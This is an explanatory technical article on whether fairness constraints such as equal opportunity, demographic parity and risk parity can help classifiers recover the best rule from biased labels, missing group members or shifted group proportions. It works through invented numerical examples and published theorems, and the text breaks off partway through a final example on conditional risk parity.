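# Can fairness constraints make classifiers more robust? Small groups, wrong labels and distribution shift

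## The question and the concepts it needs

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as job applicants into "hire" and "reject" or scans into "tumour" and "no tumour". Engineers usually build one by giving a machine learning algorithm many examples with the answers attached (the labels), and the algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces those answers. A rule that works well on average can still work badly for some group of people, so researchers sometimes train the classifier under a fairness constraint. This requires some measured quantity, such as the share of applicants accepted or the share of cases misclassified, to be equal or nearly equal across groups.

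Most researchers expect such a constraint to reduce accuracy. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) describes this trade-off as "generally accepted as ubiquitous". The argument is that training selects the rule with the lowest error from a set of possible rules. A constraint removes some rules from that set, so the best remaining rule can match the best rule overall but cannot beat it.

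The argument is sound, but it concerns error on the data the algorithm is trained on. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) point out that these data may be corrupt or come from the wrong population. An unconstrained search then minimizes the wrong error, and adding a constraint may raise the error in training but lower it on the cases that matter. They prove that under some kinds of bias one particular constraint recovers the best possible classifier.

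### A worked example

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the rule with the lowest average loss on the training data, where the loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. The Bayes-optimal classifier is the rule with the lowest possible error on a given distribution, or population of cases. It still makes mistakes whenever the available features do not fully determine the answer. The target distribution is the population on which we want the classifier to be accurate.

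In an invented example, an employer has records of 1,000 past applicants from two groups, A and B. The algorithm receives each applicant's group and whether their test score was high or low. A manager recorded whether each applicant was qualified. The manager judged everyone in group A correctly but marked 40% of the qualified people in group B as unqualified, at both score levels.

| Group | Test score | Applicants | Truly qualified | Recorded as qualified |
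|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | High | 400 | 300 | 300 |
| A | Low | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| B | High | 100 | 75 | 45 |
| B | Low | 100 | 25 | 15 |

The Bayes-optimal rule accepts high scorers and rejects low scorers in both groups. It makes 250 mistakes on the true labels, and no rule based on group and score can make fewer. ERM uses the recorded labels in the last column. Among B's high scorers, 45 are recorded as qualified and 55 as unqualified, so rejecting them all gives fewer mistakes on the records. ERM therefore accepts only A's high scorers. This rule makes 260 mistakes on the recorded labels, compared with 270 for the Bayes-optimal rule, but it makes 300 on the true labels, compared with 250.

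Demographic parity requires that every group receive positive predictions at the same rate. The ERM rule fails this test because it accepts 50% of A and 0% of B. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equal opportunity, which requires only that people with positive labels be accepted at the same rate in every group (the true positive rate). ERM fails this test too, with rates of 75% for A and 0% for B. The Bayes-optimal rule passes both tests even on the faulty records. It accepts half of each group, including 300 of A's 400 recorded positives and 45 of B's 60, which is 75% in each case. It also has the lowest recorded error of all the rules that satisfy either constraint. An employer who imposed either constraint would therefore make fifty fewer actual errors than with ERM, although the records would show ten more.

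An employer who strictly enforced either of two other common constraints on the recorded labels would rule out the best classifier. Equalized odds (also called separation), again from Hardt and colleagues, adds the requirement that the false positive rate, the share of people with a negative label whom the rule accepts, be the same in every group. On the true labels, the Bayes-optimal rule has a false positive rate of 25% in both groups. On the recorded labels, the rate for B is 55 out of 140, or 39%, because 30 of those 55 people are qualified but wrongly labeled unqualified. Risk parity, which Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues study in *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?* (2020), requires the same average loss, or error rate, in every group. The Bayes-optimal rule meets this requirement on the true labels but not on the recorded ones, where its error rate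 is 25% in A and 35% in B.

In the example, half of each group is truly qualified, so a perfect predictor satisfies demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues note that when the true shares differ, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor. It also permits careful selection in one group and careless selection in the other, as long as the percentages selected match.

### From constraint to penalty

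Few training algorithms can handle a hard constraint directly, so engineers turn it into a price. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, start from the constrained problem, which is to minimize the error err(h) over classifiers h while keeping each group gap within an allowed slack. They then attach a multiplier λ, never negative, to each constraint and work with

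err(h) + the sum over constraints of λ × (gap − slack).

The solution is the equilibrium of a two-player game. One player chooses the classifier that minimizes this total, and the other raises the multipliers on the constraints that the classifier violates. Each of the first player's moves is ordinary training on reweighted examples. The result is a randomized classifier, a weighted mixture of the classifiers the first player chose during the game.

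A simpler version fixes λ in advance. In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan added to the usual loss λ times the squared difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities. This squared difference is zero at parity and smooth enough for standard training software. To choose λ, *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) uses a common method in its comparison experiments, retraining over a grid of values and keeping the smallest λ that satisfies the constraint.

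*Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) restates a formula from earlier work that shows how the penalty changes decisions. Suppose the classifier knows each person's group, both kinds of mistake count equally, and the penalty targets the difference in acceptance rates. Without the penalty, the best rule accepts anyone whose chance of being positive exceeds ½. With it, the threshold for group A rises to ½ + λ(1 − p) and the threshold for group B falls to ½ − λp, where p is A's share of the population.

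For the employer, p is 0.8, and the recorded chance that a high scorer from B is qualified is 0.45. A λ below 0.0625 has no effect. Between 0.0625 and about 0.44, the penalized problem yields the Bayes-optimal rule. Above that, the resulting rule accepts every applicant from B, including low scorers, because this form of the penalty keeps rewarding a higher acceptance rate for B even after the two groups' rates are equal. Penalizing the squared gap would remove that reward once the rates are equal. With either penalty, the result depends on the weight, and the employer can't determine from the faulty records which weight is right for the true labels.

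### What can be wrong with the training data

Label noise means that recorded labels differ from the true ones. Uniform noise flips every label with the same probability. Class-dependent noise flips positives and negatives at different rates, and group-dependent noise flips labels at different rates in different groups. The manager's errors are both class- and group-dependent, since they affect only qualified people in B. If the manager had instead mislabelled a random 20% of everyone, the share of high scorers recorded as qualified would have dropped from 75% to 65% in each group. That is still a majority, so ERM would have found the right rule on its own with plentiful data.

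Under-representation can mean that a whole group is scarce in the data, or that a particular part of it is. Blum and Stangl study the second case, in which positive examples from the disadvantaged group are missing. If the employer's files had correct labels but had lost more than two thirds of B's qualified applicants, unqualified people would outnumber qualified ones even among B's high scorers, and ERM would again reject everyone from B. Scarcity of the whole group doesn't change those proportions, but it does harm by leaving too few examples to learn from, or by letting the larger group dominate a rule that both must share. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) compares scarcity of the disadvantaged group with flipped labels among its positives, and reports that flipped labels affected equal opportunity considerably more.

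A sub-population is any subset of the data that shares a trait, such as a demographic group, a class or a cluster of similar images. A tail sub-population has few training examples compared with the largest sub-population. Image collections often have a long tail of these small sub-populations, and researchers have tried fairness penalties there too.

Distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the target distribution. It comes in several kinds, which the employer's case can illustrate:

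- *Sub-population shift*: the proportions of groups change while the data within each stay the same. If B grows from 20% to 50% of applicants, the true error of the ERM rule climbs from 30% to 37.5%, while the Bayes-optimal rule stays at 25%.
- *Covariate shift*: the features change in frequency, but their relation to the label holds. More high scorers apply, and a high score means what it meant before.
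- *Label shift*: the share of qualified people changes, but qualified people score as they did before, and so do unqualified ones.

The relation between features and labels can also change, for instance when coaching makes high scores common among unqualified people. A rule that relied on the old relation then fails, no matter how well its designers balanced it between groups.

### Three claims that sound alike

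"Fairness improves accuracy" can mean that a constraint makes a classifier more accurate on new cases from the same distribution as the training data. With unlimited data this is impossible, by the argument about removing rules from the set. With limited data it is possible, because an algorithm can fit chance patterns in its sample, and having fewer rules to choose from leaves it fewer ways to do so. Wick and colleagues cite an earlier remark that fairness constraints might act as a regularizer (a device against such overfitting). Developers of fairness penalties do not generally promise this benefit. *fairret* (2023), which presents a family of such penalties, states that their purpose is not to improve generalization.

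A second claim is that the constraint helps on a corrected version of the data, with the wrong labels fixed or the missing people added back. The employer's case and Blum and Stangl's theorem are both examples. Anyone who makes this claim has to specify what was wrong with the original data, because a constraint that corrects one fault can make another worse.

The third and most ambitious claim concerns an unknown future population, such as next year's applicants or another hospital's patients. Any conclusion about that population requires an assumption about what stays the same. Maity and colleagues assume that each group's average loss is identical in training and target data. They remark that enforcing risk parity in training would otherwise be pointless, since the parity might not carry over. Evidence for the second claim is therefore weak evidence for the third. For example, correcting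 for a manager's prejudice does not protect a classifier if a test stops measuring ability.

### Why the test data decide whether a trade-off appears

Developers usually split one dataset at random into a training part and a test part. Any prejudice in the labels is then in both parts, so predictions that reproduce it are counted as correct. In the employer's case, the same two classifiers show a trade-off when tested on recorded labels (26% error without the constraint, 27% with it) and a gain when tested on true labels (30% without, 25% with).

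Wick and colleagues found this reversal in simulations, where they could create the true labels themselves. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, found it in real data. They used records of 856 school pupils, labelled both with people's guesses about how each pupil would do and with the actual results. They trained classifiers on the guesses, using various fairness methods. Fairer models were less accurate when scored against further guesses but more accurate when scored against the actual results. The methods that looked best on the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy did worse on the actual results. One small dataset cannot show how common this is, and datasets with two sets of labels are rare.

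In *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) prove that if a classifier satisfies equal opportunity but loses accuracy on the given data, there always exist ideal distributions on which it is both fair and optimal. The theorem does not guarantee that the real population is one of them. If the recorded labels were right, the lost accuracy is a real loss. When Wick and colleagues simulated groups whose true rates differed, enforcing demographic parity lowered accuracy even on the true labels when there was little label bias, and began to help only once they had added enough.

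Measured unfairness can also depend on the test data. *How to be fair?* (2024) shows that selective sampling can distort a model's measured gap in acceptance rates, but that wrong test labels do not change it, because computing the gap requires no labels.

### Levelling down

An equality constraint requires a measure, such as the error rate, to be equal across groups but doesn't specify its value. Hardt and colleagues note that a predictor that gives everyone the same answer trivially satisfies equalized odds. Levelling down means reaching equality by making the better-served groups worse off without helping the others.

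If the employer applied risk parity to the faulty records, it would have to equalize the two groups' recorded error rates. B's cannot go below 30%, the rate when the whole group is rejected, while A's can go as low as 25%. The employer could equalize them with the fewest recorded errors by still rejecting everyone from B and making worse decisions for A, for instance by turning away 80 of A's 400 high scorers at random. Both recorded error rates would then be 30%. The true number of mistakes would rise from 300 without any constraint to 340, and B's applicants would be no better off.

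Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, explain why milder forms of this are common. Software that maximizes accuracy under an equality constraint changes the decisions that reduce accuracy least, which are the uncertain cases in every group. It raises the worse-off group's rate part of the way and lowers the better-off group's rate to meet it. They saw both changes when they ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. In a cancer-screening system, lowering a group's rate means missing more tumours. They propose a minimum rate for every group instead, which helps the worst-served group without requiring worse results for anyone else.

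A smaller gap is therefore no evidence that a constraint has helped anybody. Judging whether it has helped requires each group's accuracy, and above all the worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the sub-population where the model does worst.

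## Theorems on recovering the best classifier from biased data

The employer example was a single invented case in which either of two constraints led training to the best rule. Blum and Stangl prove a more general result. For a simplified population and specified kinds of bias in its training data, they show exactly when the equal opportunity constraint recovers the Bayes-optimal classifier.

### The model

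The population consists of groups A and B, and B's share of it is r. Each group has its own best rule. If one rule suited both groups, an engineer could learn it from A's data alone. The two rules accept the same share of their groups and have the same irreducible error rate, η. Errors occur at random, so a person the best rule accepts is truly positive with probability 1 − η, and a person it rejects is truly positive with probability η. Both groups therefore have the same base rate, which is the share of people who are truly positive.

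A's training data are an accurate sample. B's pass through a filter with three settings:

- β_pos is the probability that a truly positive member of B stays in the data.
- β_neg is the probability that a truly negative member of B stays in the data.
- ν is the probability that a positive who stays gets a negative label.

The employer's case fits this model, with r = 0.2, η = 0.25, both survival rates equal to 1, and ν = 0.4.

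If η = 1/3, β_pos = 1/3, β_neg = 1 and ν = 0, two thirds of B's positives are missing from the records, but no one else is missing and no labels are wrong. Suppose the population has 3,600 people, a quarter of them in B, and the best rules accept half of each group.

| Group | Best rule | Truly positive | Truly negative | Positives in records | Negatives in records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accept | 900 | 450 | 900 | 450 |
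| A | Reject | 450 | 900 | 450 | 900 |
| B | Accept | 300 | 150 | 100 | 150 |
| B | Reject | 150 | 300 | 50 | 300 |

Among the members of B who deserve acceptance, recorded negatives now outnumber recorded positives by 150 to 100. ERM rejects them, and so rejects all of B. On the true population, it makes 900 mistakes in A and 450 in B, an error of 37.5%, compared with 1,200 mistakes, or 33.3%, for the best rules.

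This failure depends on η. If η were zero and the labels were correct, the best rule for B would accept only positives. The filter would leave few of them in the data, but ERM would still find the rule without a fairness constraint, given enough data. When η is above zero, some of the people the best rule accepts are negatives, and the filter raises their share. In general, ERM rejects these people when (1 − η)β_pos(1 − 2ν) is smaller than ηβ_neg.

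### Why equal opportunity helps

The filter removes or relabels B's positives without regard to their features, so the features of the remaining positives are distributed as before. In the example, the best rule accepts 100 of B's 150 recorded positives and 300 of the 450 true ones, which is two thirds in both cases. It also accepts two thirds of A's positives, so it satisfies equal opportunity even on the faulty records.

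Unconstrained ERM accepts two thirds of A's positives and none of B's, making 1,050 mistakes on the records. Under the constraint, training could keep rejecting all of B only by rejecting all of A too. Because A's data are clean, that would result in 1,500 mistakes, compared with 1,100 for the best rules, so constrained training does not reject all of B.

Blum and Stangl compare each candidate pair of fair rules with the best rules to show that no other fair pair does better. A candidate may reject some people whom the best rule accepts and also accept some whom it rejects. Shrinking both deviations together, at rates that keep the true positive rate fixed, always lowers the recorded error until only one kind is left. The remaining candidates lie between the best rules and either rejecting everybody or accepting everybody. Recorded error changes linearly along both paths, so its minimum is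 at an end. The best rules therefore have the lowest recorded error if their error is lower than that of both rejecting everybody and accepting everybody.

They beat rejecting everybody when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β_pos(1 − 2ν) − ηβ_neg] > 0,

and they beat accepting everybody when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β_neg − ηβ_pos(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

The first term in both expressions is the margin by which A's clean data favour the right decision, weighted by A's share of the population. The bracket contains B's margin, which the filter may have made negative. If it is negative, A's term must be large enough to keep the whole expression positive. In the example, the first expression is (1 − r)/3 − r/9, which is positive when r is below 3/4. The second is positive for any r.

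When B is larger than that, the constraint does harm. If B makes up 80% of the population, constrained training levels down by rejecting everyone in both groups, which gives a true error of 50%. ERM still treats A correctly and has an error of 46.7%.

When B is small, the theorem holds even under heavy bias. If r is at most 1/4 and η is below 1/3, both conditions hold for every survival rate above zero and every ν below 1. The best rules would still be recovered even if 99% of B's positives were labelled negative.

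That guarantee assumes unlimited data and is hard to use with a finite sample. If 99% of B's 450 positives in the example were mislabelled, about five would still have the right label. Engineers would have to estimate B's true positive rate from those five, with a standard error of about 21 percentage points. The standard error is about 4 points with the 150 recorded positives in the original example.

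### Other constraints and reweighting

Instead of equal opportunity, an engineer could impose a different constraint or reweight the data, counting B's recorded positives more heavily until they make up the same share of B as positives do of A. In the table below, "yes" for a constraint assumes that the two recovery conditions hold, and "no" means that the method can fail even when they do.

| Method | B's positives missing | B's positives mislabelled | Missing examples and wrong labels |
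|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Equalized odds | Yes | No | No |
| Demographic parity | No | Yes | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |

Equalized odds works when people are missing from the data, because the filter doesn't change B's false positive rate either. It fails when labels are wrong, as in the employer's case, even when η is zero.

Demographic parity has the opposite weakness. If η is zero, half of each group is positive and half of B's positives are missing, the best rules accept half of A's records but only a third of B's, so demographic parity excludes those rules. Wrong labels do not affect acceptance rates, so Blum and Stangl are too harsh when they conclude that demographic parity is inadequate for wrong labels as well. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2024) derives recovery conditions for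 demographic parity. When nobody is missing, these reduce to 1 − 2η > 2rν(1 − η), the same condition that equal opportunity requires.

Sharma and Deshpande's conditions allow recovery in Blum and Stangl's counterexample, where people are missing from the data. The two results are compatible because Sharma and Deshpande's proof computes acceptance rates over the features of the whole population, as if the filter had removed nobody. An engineer who has only the surviving records can't compute those rates, so the counterexample still holds for that engineer.

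A fairness constraint can still help when it fails to recover the best rules. In the worked example, training with demographic parity finds the right rule for A. In B, the trained classifier accepts everyone it should, plus a seventh of the people it should reject. Its true error is 33.9%, compared with 37.5% for ERM and 33.3% for the best possible classifier.

Reweighting also does well there. Counting each of B's recorded positives three times restores the true proportions, and ERM then finds the best rules. Unlike equal opportunity, reweighting would still work if B made up 80% of the population. But it can fail when two faults in the data cancel out in the totals. Blum and Stangl give such a case, with η equal to zero. If B has 120 members, of whom 30 are positive, two thirds of the 90 negatives go missing and half of the 30 positives get negative labels. The records then show 15 positives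 among 60 people, which is still a quarter. Since A also has a quarter, reweighting changes nothing. Yet the people who deserve acceptance now have 15 positive and 15 negative labels. With any further mislabelling, ERM rejects them, whereas equal opportunity still recovers the best rules.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026) argue in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* that fairness methods can seem to improve accuracy merely because researchers compare them with ERM on uncorrected data. Although they study a different fault, in which the labels are correct but the groups appear in the wrong proportions, the same objection applies to Blum and Stangl's simpler cases. In the worked example, equal opportunity gains nothing over ERM on reweighted data, since both find the best rules. Its advantage over reweighting is that the engineer doesn't need to know which faults occurred, as long as they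 are of the kinds the model allows.

### Sharma and Deshpande's extensions

Blum and Stangl built their proof around one constraint and one very regular population. Sharma and Deshpande start from the regression function, s, which is the probability that a person with given features and group is truly positive. They show that the filter turns B's s into

s′ = (1 − ν)s / [(1 − c)s + c], where c = β_neg/β_pos.

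A linear fractional transformation is one linear expression divided by another. In the worked example c is 3, so a true probability of 2/3 becomes 0.4 and one of 1/3 becomes 1/7. These recorded probabilities are wrong, but people who are more likely to be positive still have higher ones. ERM's cut-off is too high for B, because it accepts people whose recorded probability is at least 1/2, which corresponds to a true probability of 3/4, and nobody in B reaches that. The best fair classifier uses a separate cut-off for each group. It recovers the best rules if both cut-offs, converted back to true probabilities, fall between 1/3 and 2/3, where nobody's true probability lies.

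Other kinds of bias have the same form. *How to be fair?* shows that selective sampling multiplies the odds of a positive label by a constant within each group, and that label errors depending only on the group and the true label change the probability of a positive label linearly. Both changes preserve the order of these probabilities within a group as long as its two flip rates add up to less than 1. But the right order isn't enough for equal opportunity to recover the best rules. If some of B's negatives also received positive labels, B's measured true positive rate would be a mixture of its real true and false positive rates, and the best rules would generally violate the constraint.

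For Blum and Stangl's population, Sharma and Deshpande prove that the two recovery conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They also relax the assumption that everyone's label has the same chance of disagreeing with the best rule. Under Massart noise, this chance can vary from person to person but must stay at or below some limit under one half. The same conditions, with η replaced by that limit, still guarantee recovery if the best rules satisfy equal opportunity on the true data.

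That last requirement doesn't follow from equal acceptance rates and equal base rates, though the paper treats it as if it did. Suppose the best rules accept half of each group. In group A, 70% of the accepted and 30% of the rejected are positive, while in group B the figures are 90% and 10%. Half of each group is positive, yet the true positive rates are 70% and 90%. Enforcing equal opportunity would rule out the best classifier even on perfect data. So the extension covers uneven noise only when it leaves the two true positive rates equal.

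Real populations rarely have an empty gap between likely positives and likely negatives. Sharma and Deshpande create one with reject-option classifiers, which may decline to decide a case, for instance by passing it to a person, and incur a fixed penalty δ for doing so. The best such classifier declines whenever the probability of a positive label lies between δ and 1 − δ. Their theorem covers any distribution on which this classifier satisfies equal opportunity among the cases it decides. If the recovery conditions hold with δ in place of η, the classifier produced by constrained training on the biased data should agree with it on all those cases. But one step of the proof assumes that no case has a probability between δ and 1 − δ. As written, the proof therefore covers only populations where the best classifier never declines, although the theorem was supposed to cover others too.

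Sharma and Deshpande also prove a theorem without assuming that training can choose any possible rule. Engineers usually search a limited set, such as linear rules, and the best rule in that set need not be a cut-off on s. The theorem assumes that this best rule satisfies equal opportunity and is robust, meaning that it stays the best in the set under any linear fractional change to s within a tolerance ε of no change. Sharma and Deshpande prove that the rule is recovered if two inequalities similar to the earlier ones hold and β_pos is within a fraction ε of β_neg.

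The extra requirement is severe because B's positives and negatives must disappear at nearly the same rate, although B as a whole may be very scarce. The worked example does not meet it for any ε, because its filter changes which rule is best. The theorem is more useful for wrong labels. If ε is 0.05, B is a fifth of the population and nobody is missing, robustness alone guarantees that ERM finds the right rule when up to 5% of B's positives have the wrong label. Adding equal opportunity raises this limit to 25%.

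Finally, Sharma and Deshpande consider bias that recurs, for example when each year's records come only from people whom the previous year's biased process let through. Several filters in a row can still be described by one linear fractional transformation. They conclude that if each round removes some negatives, recovery eventually becomes impossible, and they calculate a maximum number of rounds. This can't be right in general, because if every round removes equal shares of B's positives and negatives, B shrinks but its composition stays the same, and with unlimited data even ERM keeps finding the best rules.

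Their limit for the case in which no negatives disappear is more informative. Under that limit, recovery in the worked example is possible after any number of rounds, as long as B is less than half the population. A finite dataset would run out of B's positives, however. After five rounds, fewer than two of the original 450 would remain.

### How much the assumptions matter

The most questionable assumption is that the groups have equal base rates. Blum and Stangl defend it for some settings by pointing to alleged crimes that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. Where base rates do differ, the theorem's conclusion can fail badly. If B's best rule in the worked example accepts only a quarter of the group, B's base rate falls from 50% to about 42%. Training with equal opportunity then accepts 300 of the 675 people in B who should be rejected. The true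 error is 36.1%, compared with 35.4% for ERM and 33.3% for the best rules, so the constraint now does worse than ERM instead of better.

Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, show how special the required populations are. They call a distribution ideal if its best classifier is exactly fair whatever the relative cost of the two kinds of mistake. For a single feature with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution in each class and group, they prove that a distribution is ideal for equal opportunity only if three things match across groups:

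- the base rate;
- the distance between the average positive and the average negative, measured in standard deviations of the positives;
- the ratio of the positives' spread to the negatives' spread.

For a single cost ratio, such as the usual one that counts both kinds of mistake equally, these equalities are sufficient but not always necessary. Still, a test that separates strong from weak candidates better in one group than in the other would normally violate them. The paper proposes computing the nearest ideal distribution and shifting the data towards it, instead of changing the classifier.

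Engineers can't check these equalities on biased records without further assumptions. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) may offer a way to do so. It estimates the best accuracy available at each level of fairness from soft labels, which are probabilities, such as 0.7, in place of a yes or no. If the estimate shows that perfect fairness doesn't reduce accuracy, the best classifier is fair. But the soft labels would have to come from a source without the bias in question, and anyone with many such labels could train on them directly.

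The theorem also requires that positives disappear or get wrong labels regardless of their features. *How to be fair?* makes the same assumption and calls it a simplification needed for the mathematics. In practice, a prejudiced manager might be especially reluctant to recognize the most impressive members of B. Suppose that, of the 300 positives who vanish in the worked example, 250 are people whom the best rule accepts. The rule would then accept only 50 of the 150 who remain, so its measured true positive rate in B would be one third, and the constraint would exclude it.

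A's data have to be clean as well. If two thirds of A's positives had also vanished, ERM would reject everyone in both groups. That outcome satisfies equal opportunity perfectly, so the constraint would change nothing. (An adversary who chooses which records to corrupt is a harder problem again.)

Blum and Stangl also assume that each person's group is available to the classifier or can be inferred from the other features. Law or policy may forbid using the group, and inferred groups are sometimes wrong. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (2024) measures the extra error when a classifier must satisfy a fairness constraint without access to the group. If the constraint is too strict, this extra error may approach a constant, leaving the classifier with little predictive value.

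Limited data cause problems even when group membership is known. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) study how closely a designer can approach the best combinations of fairness and accuracy when a single model serves several groups and the sample is finite. They find that the shortfall affects the groups unequally, and they derive how best to divide a sample between them. In Blum and Stangl's setting, group B has few usable positive examples by construction, so the true positive rate is hardest to measure for the group that the constraint is supposed to help.

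Collecting more data may not solve this if the classifier's decisions determine which cases it observes. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) analyses an algorithm that corrects its biased estimates as new cases arrive but explores only a limited range of them. When a fairness constraint lowers a group's cut-off and so selects more of its members, the algorithm observes a narrower range of cases and takes longer to correct its estimates. A constraint could therefore improve the current classifier but delay correction of the bias in the data.

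Researchers who know how the bias arose have an alternative to constraints. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) describes the biasing process as a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others, and trains the classifier to predict the labels as they were before the bias. This approach can also represent biased features, which Blum and Stangl's filter cannot. However, the engineer has to specify the process, and the correction will be wrong if the specification is wrong. Equal opportunity requires no estimate of β_pos, β_neg or ν, but relying on it still means assuming that the bias took a particular form.

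## Theorems on changed group proportions

A dataset with correct labels and an accurate sample of each group can still mislead ERM if it contains the groups in the wrong proportions, a problem called sub-population shift. Maity and colleagues give the example of a program that screens résumés for technical jobs. Its training records contain few women, but many more women now apply. Blum and Stangl's filter, by contrast, distorted the make-up of group B itself.

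A theorem in the later version of Maity and colleagues' paper gives the exact group proportions at which risk parity switches from lowering the error on the target distribution to raising it. This is a more cautious claim than the title of an early version, *There Is No Trade-Off*.

### Risk profiles

A classifier's risk is its average loss, and its risk profile is the list of its risks in each group. With two groups the profile is a pair of numbers, such as 0.10 for the majority and 0.30 for the minority, which one can plot as a point on a chart. Because Maity and colleagues assume that group losses carry over to the target distribution, a classifier has the same profile there as in training. Its overall risk is then

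p × (majority risk) + (1 − p) × (minority risk),

where p is the majority's share. Only p differs between training and target.

This turns training into a linear problem, where searching through classifiers means searching through the set of achievable points on the chart. For a given p, all points with the same overall risk lie on a straight line, and ERM picks the point where the lowest such line touches the set. Changing p tilts the lines, so the lowest one may touch the set somewhere else. Risk parity is the diagonal on which both groups have the same risk, and constrained training picks the lowest achievable point on it. The set is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes, because an engineer can reach any point between two classifiers by using one for a random share of the cases and the other for the rest.

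The classifiers in this theory do not receive the person's group, so both groups must share a rule. This matters because a sufficiently flexible classifier that knew the group could minimize each group's risk separately, and with unlimited data the same classifier would be best for every p. Risk parity could then equalize the groups' risks only by raising the lower one. *Algorithm Design* (2021), which studies the same set of points, confirms that if the inputs reveal the group, the worse-off group already has its lowest possible error everywhere on the frontier between fairness and accuracy.

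### When parity helps and when it harms

In an invented example, the majority makes up 80% of the training data. ERM finds a classifier with a risk of 0.10 for the majority and 0.30 for the minority. Under risk parity, the best achievable risk is 0.18 for both groups. A third classifier favours the minority, with a risk of 0.28 for the majority and 0.12 for the minority. Suppose that no other classifier improves on these three and their mixtures. The table gives the overall risk for different target populations.

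| Majority's share of the target | ERM | Risk parity | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in training | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| 60% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.152 |

Under parity the risk is the same in every row, since the average of two equal numbers doesn't depend on their weights. ERM's risk rises as the majority shrinks. Finding where the two are equal gives Maity and colleagues' theorem. When ERM serves the minority worse, parity fails to improve target accuracy if the majority's target share is at least

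(minority risk under ERM − risk under parity) / (minority risk under ERM − majority risk under ERM).

Here the threshold is (0.30 − 0.18) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.6. Parity lowers the target risk only if the majority's share is below 60%, and raises it if the share is above 60%.

The threshold can never be higher than the majority's share of the training data, because ERM by definition has the lowest risk at that mix. So parity can help only if the minority's share of the target population exceeds its share of the training data by enough. In the example, the minority must grow from 20% to more than 40%. If it shrank to 10%, ERM's risk would be 0.12 and parity's would still be 0.18.

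An engineer can measure all three risks in the formula on the training data and calculate the threshold before deployment, and needs only a rough idea of the target mix. But as with equal opportunity, the estimate is poor if the minority is very small. With 20 minority records, a measured risk of 0.18 has a standard error of almost 0.09.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, prove that a classifier satisfies demographic parity exactly when its overall acceptance rate stays constant as the group mix changes. If a classifier instead accepts 80% of one group and 40% of the other, its overall rate falls steadily from 80% to 40% as the second group grows from none of the population to all of it. The largest possible change equals the gap between the groups' acceptance rates. Similarly, a classifier satisfies equal opportunity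 exactly when its true positive rate stays constant as the group mix changes among people with positive labels. Neither result implies that accuracy is stable, so an engineer worried about accuracy would need to equalize the groups' risks.

Risk parity is a particularly bad choice if one group's cases are harder to predict whichever classifier is used. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) calls such problems group-skewed, meaning that the same group has the higher risk under both the best classifier for the majority and the best classifier for the minority. *Algorithm Design* shows that part of the frontier then slopes upwards, so moving towards equality there raises the error of both groups. Suppose the best classifier for the minority had risks of 0.15 for the majority and 0.25 for the minority, and parity were achievable only at 0.27. Parity would still beat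 ERM if the majority's share fell below 15%, but the classifier with unequal risks would be better for both groups. If parity were achievable only at 0.32, it would be worse than ERM at every mix.

### Recovering the best classifier

The threshold determines when parity beats ERM. Maity and colleagues also ask when constrained training finds the best classifier for the target distribution. It can do so only if that classifier satisfies the constraint.

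Plain risk parity and unlimited data are enough to correct for the change in group proportions. If the majority makes up 50% of the target data but 80% of the training data, its weight rises by 0.3 and the minority's falls by 0.3. These changes cancel for a classifier with equal risks in both groups, so constrained training ranks the fair classifiers in the same order as it would on target data. If the best classifier overall is among them, it ranks first. Geometrically, the change in weights is at right angles to the diagonal, so it has no effect under the constraint, however large it is. The 50% row in the table is a case of full recovery.

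Conditional risk parity requires equal risks across groups among people with the same label, and a classifier that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies it. With two groups and two labels, the risk profile has four numbers, one for each combination of group and label, and the bias changes the shares of these four cells in the data. The constraint corrects for any change in the group mix among positives or among negatives, as long as the overall share of positives stays the same. A change in that overall share is not orthogonal to the constraint and can lead training to the wrong fair classifier.

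Maity and colleagues show this with a triangular set of profiles. In an invented version, three classifiers are the corners and their mixtures are the other points. In the target population, 60% of people are negative and the two groups are equally common within each label. In the training data, 40% are negative and the majority group makes up 90% of each label.

| Classifier | Error on negatives | Error on positives | Target risk | Training risk |
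|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10% in both groups | 30% in both groups | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Lenient | 30% in both groups | 10% in both groups | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Lopsided | 5% majority, 50% minority | 5% majority, 50% minority | 0.275 | 0.095 |

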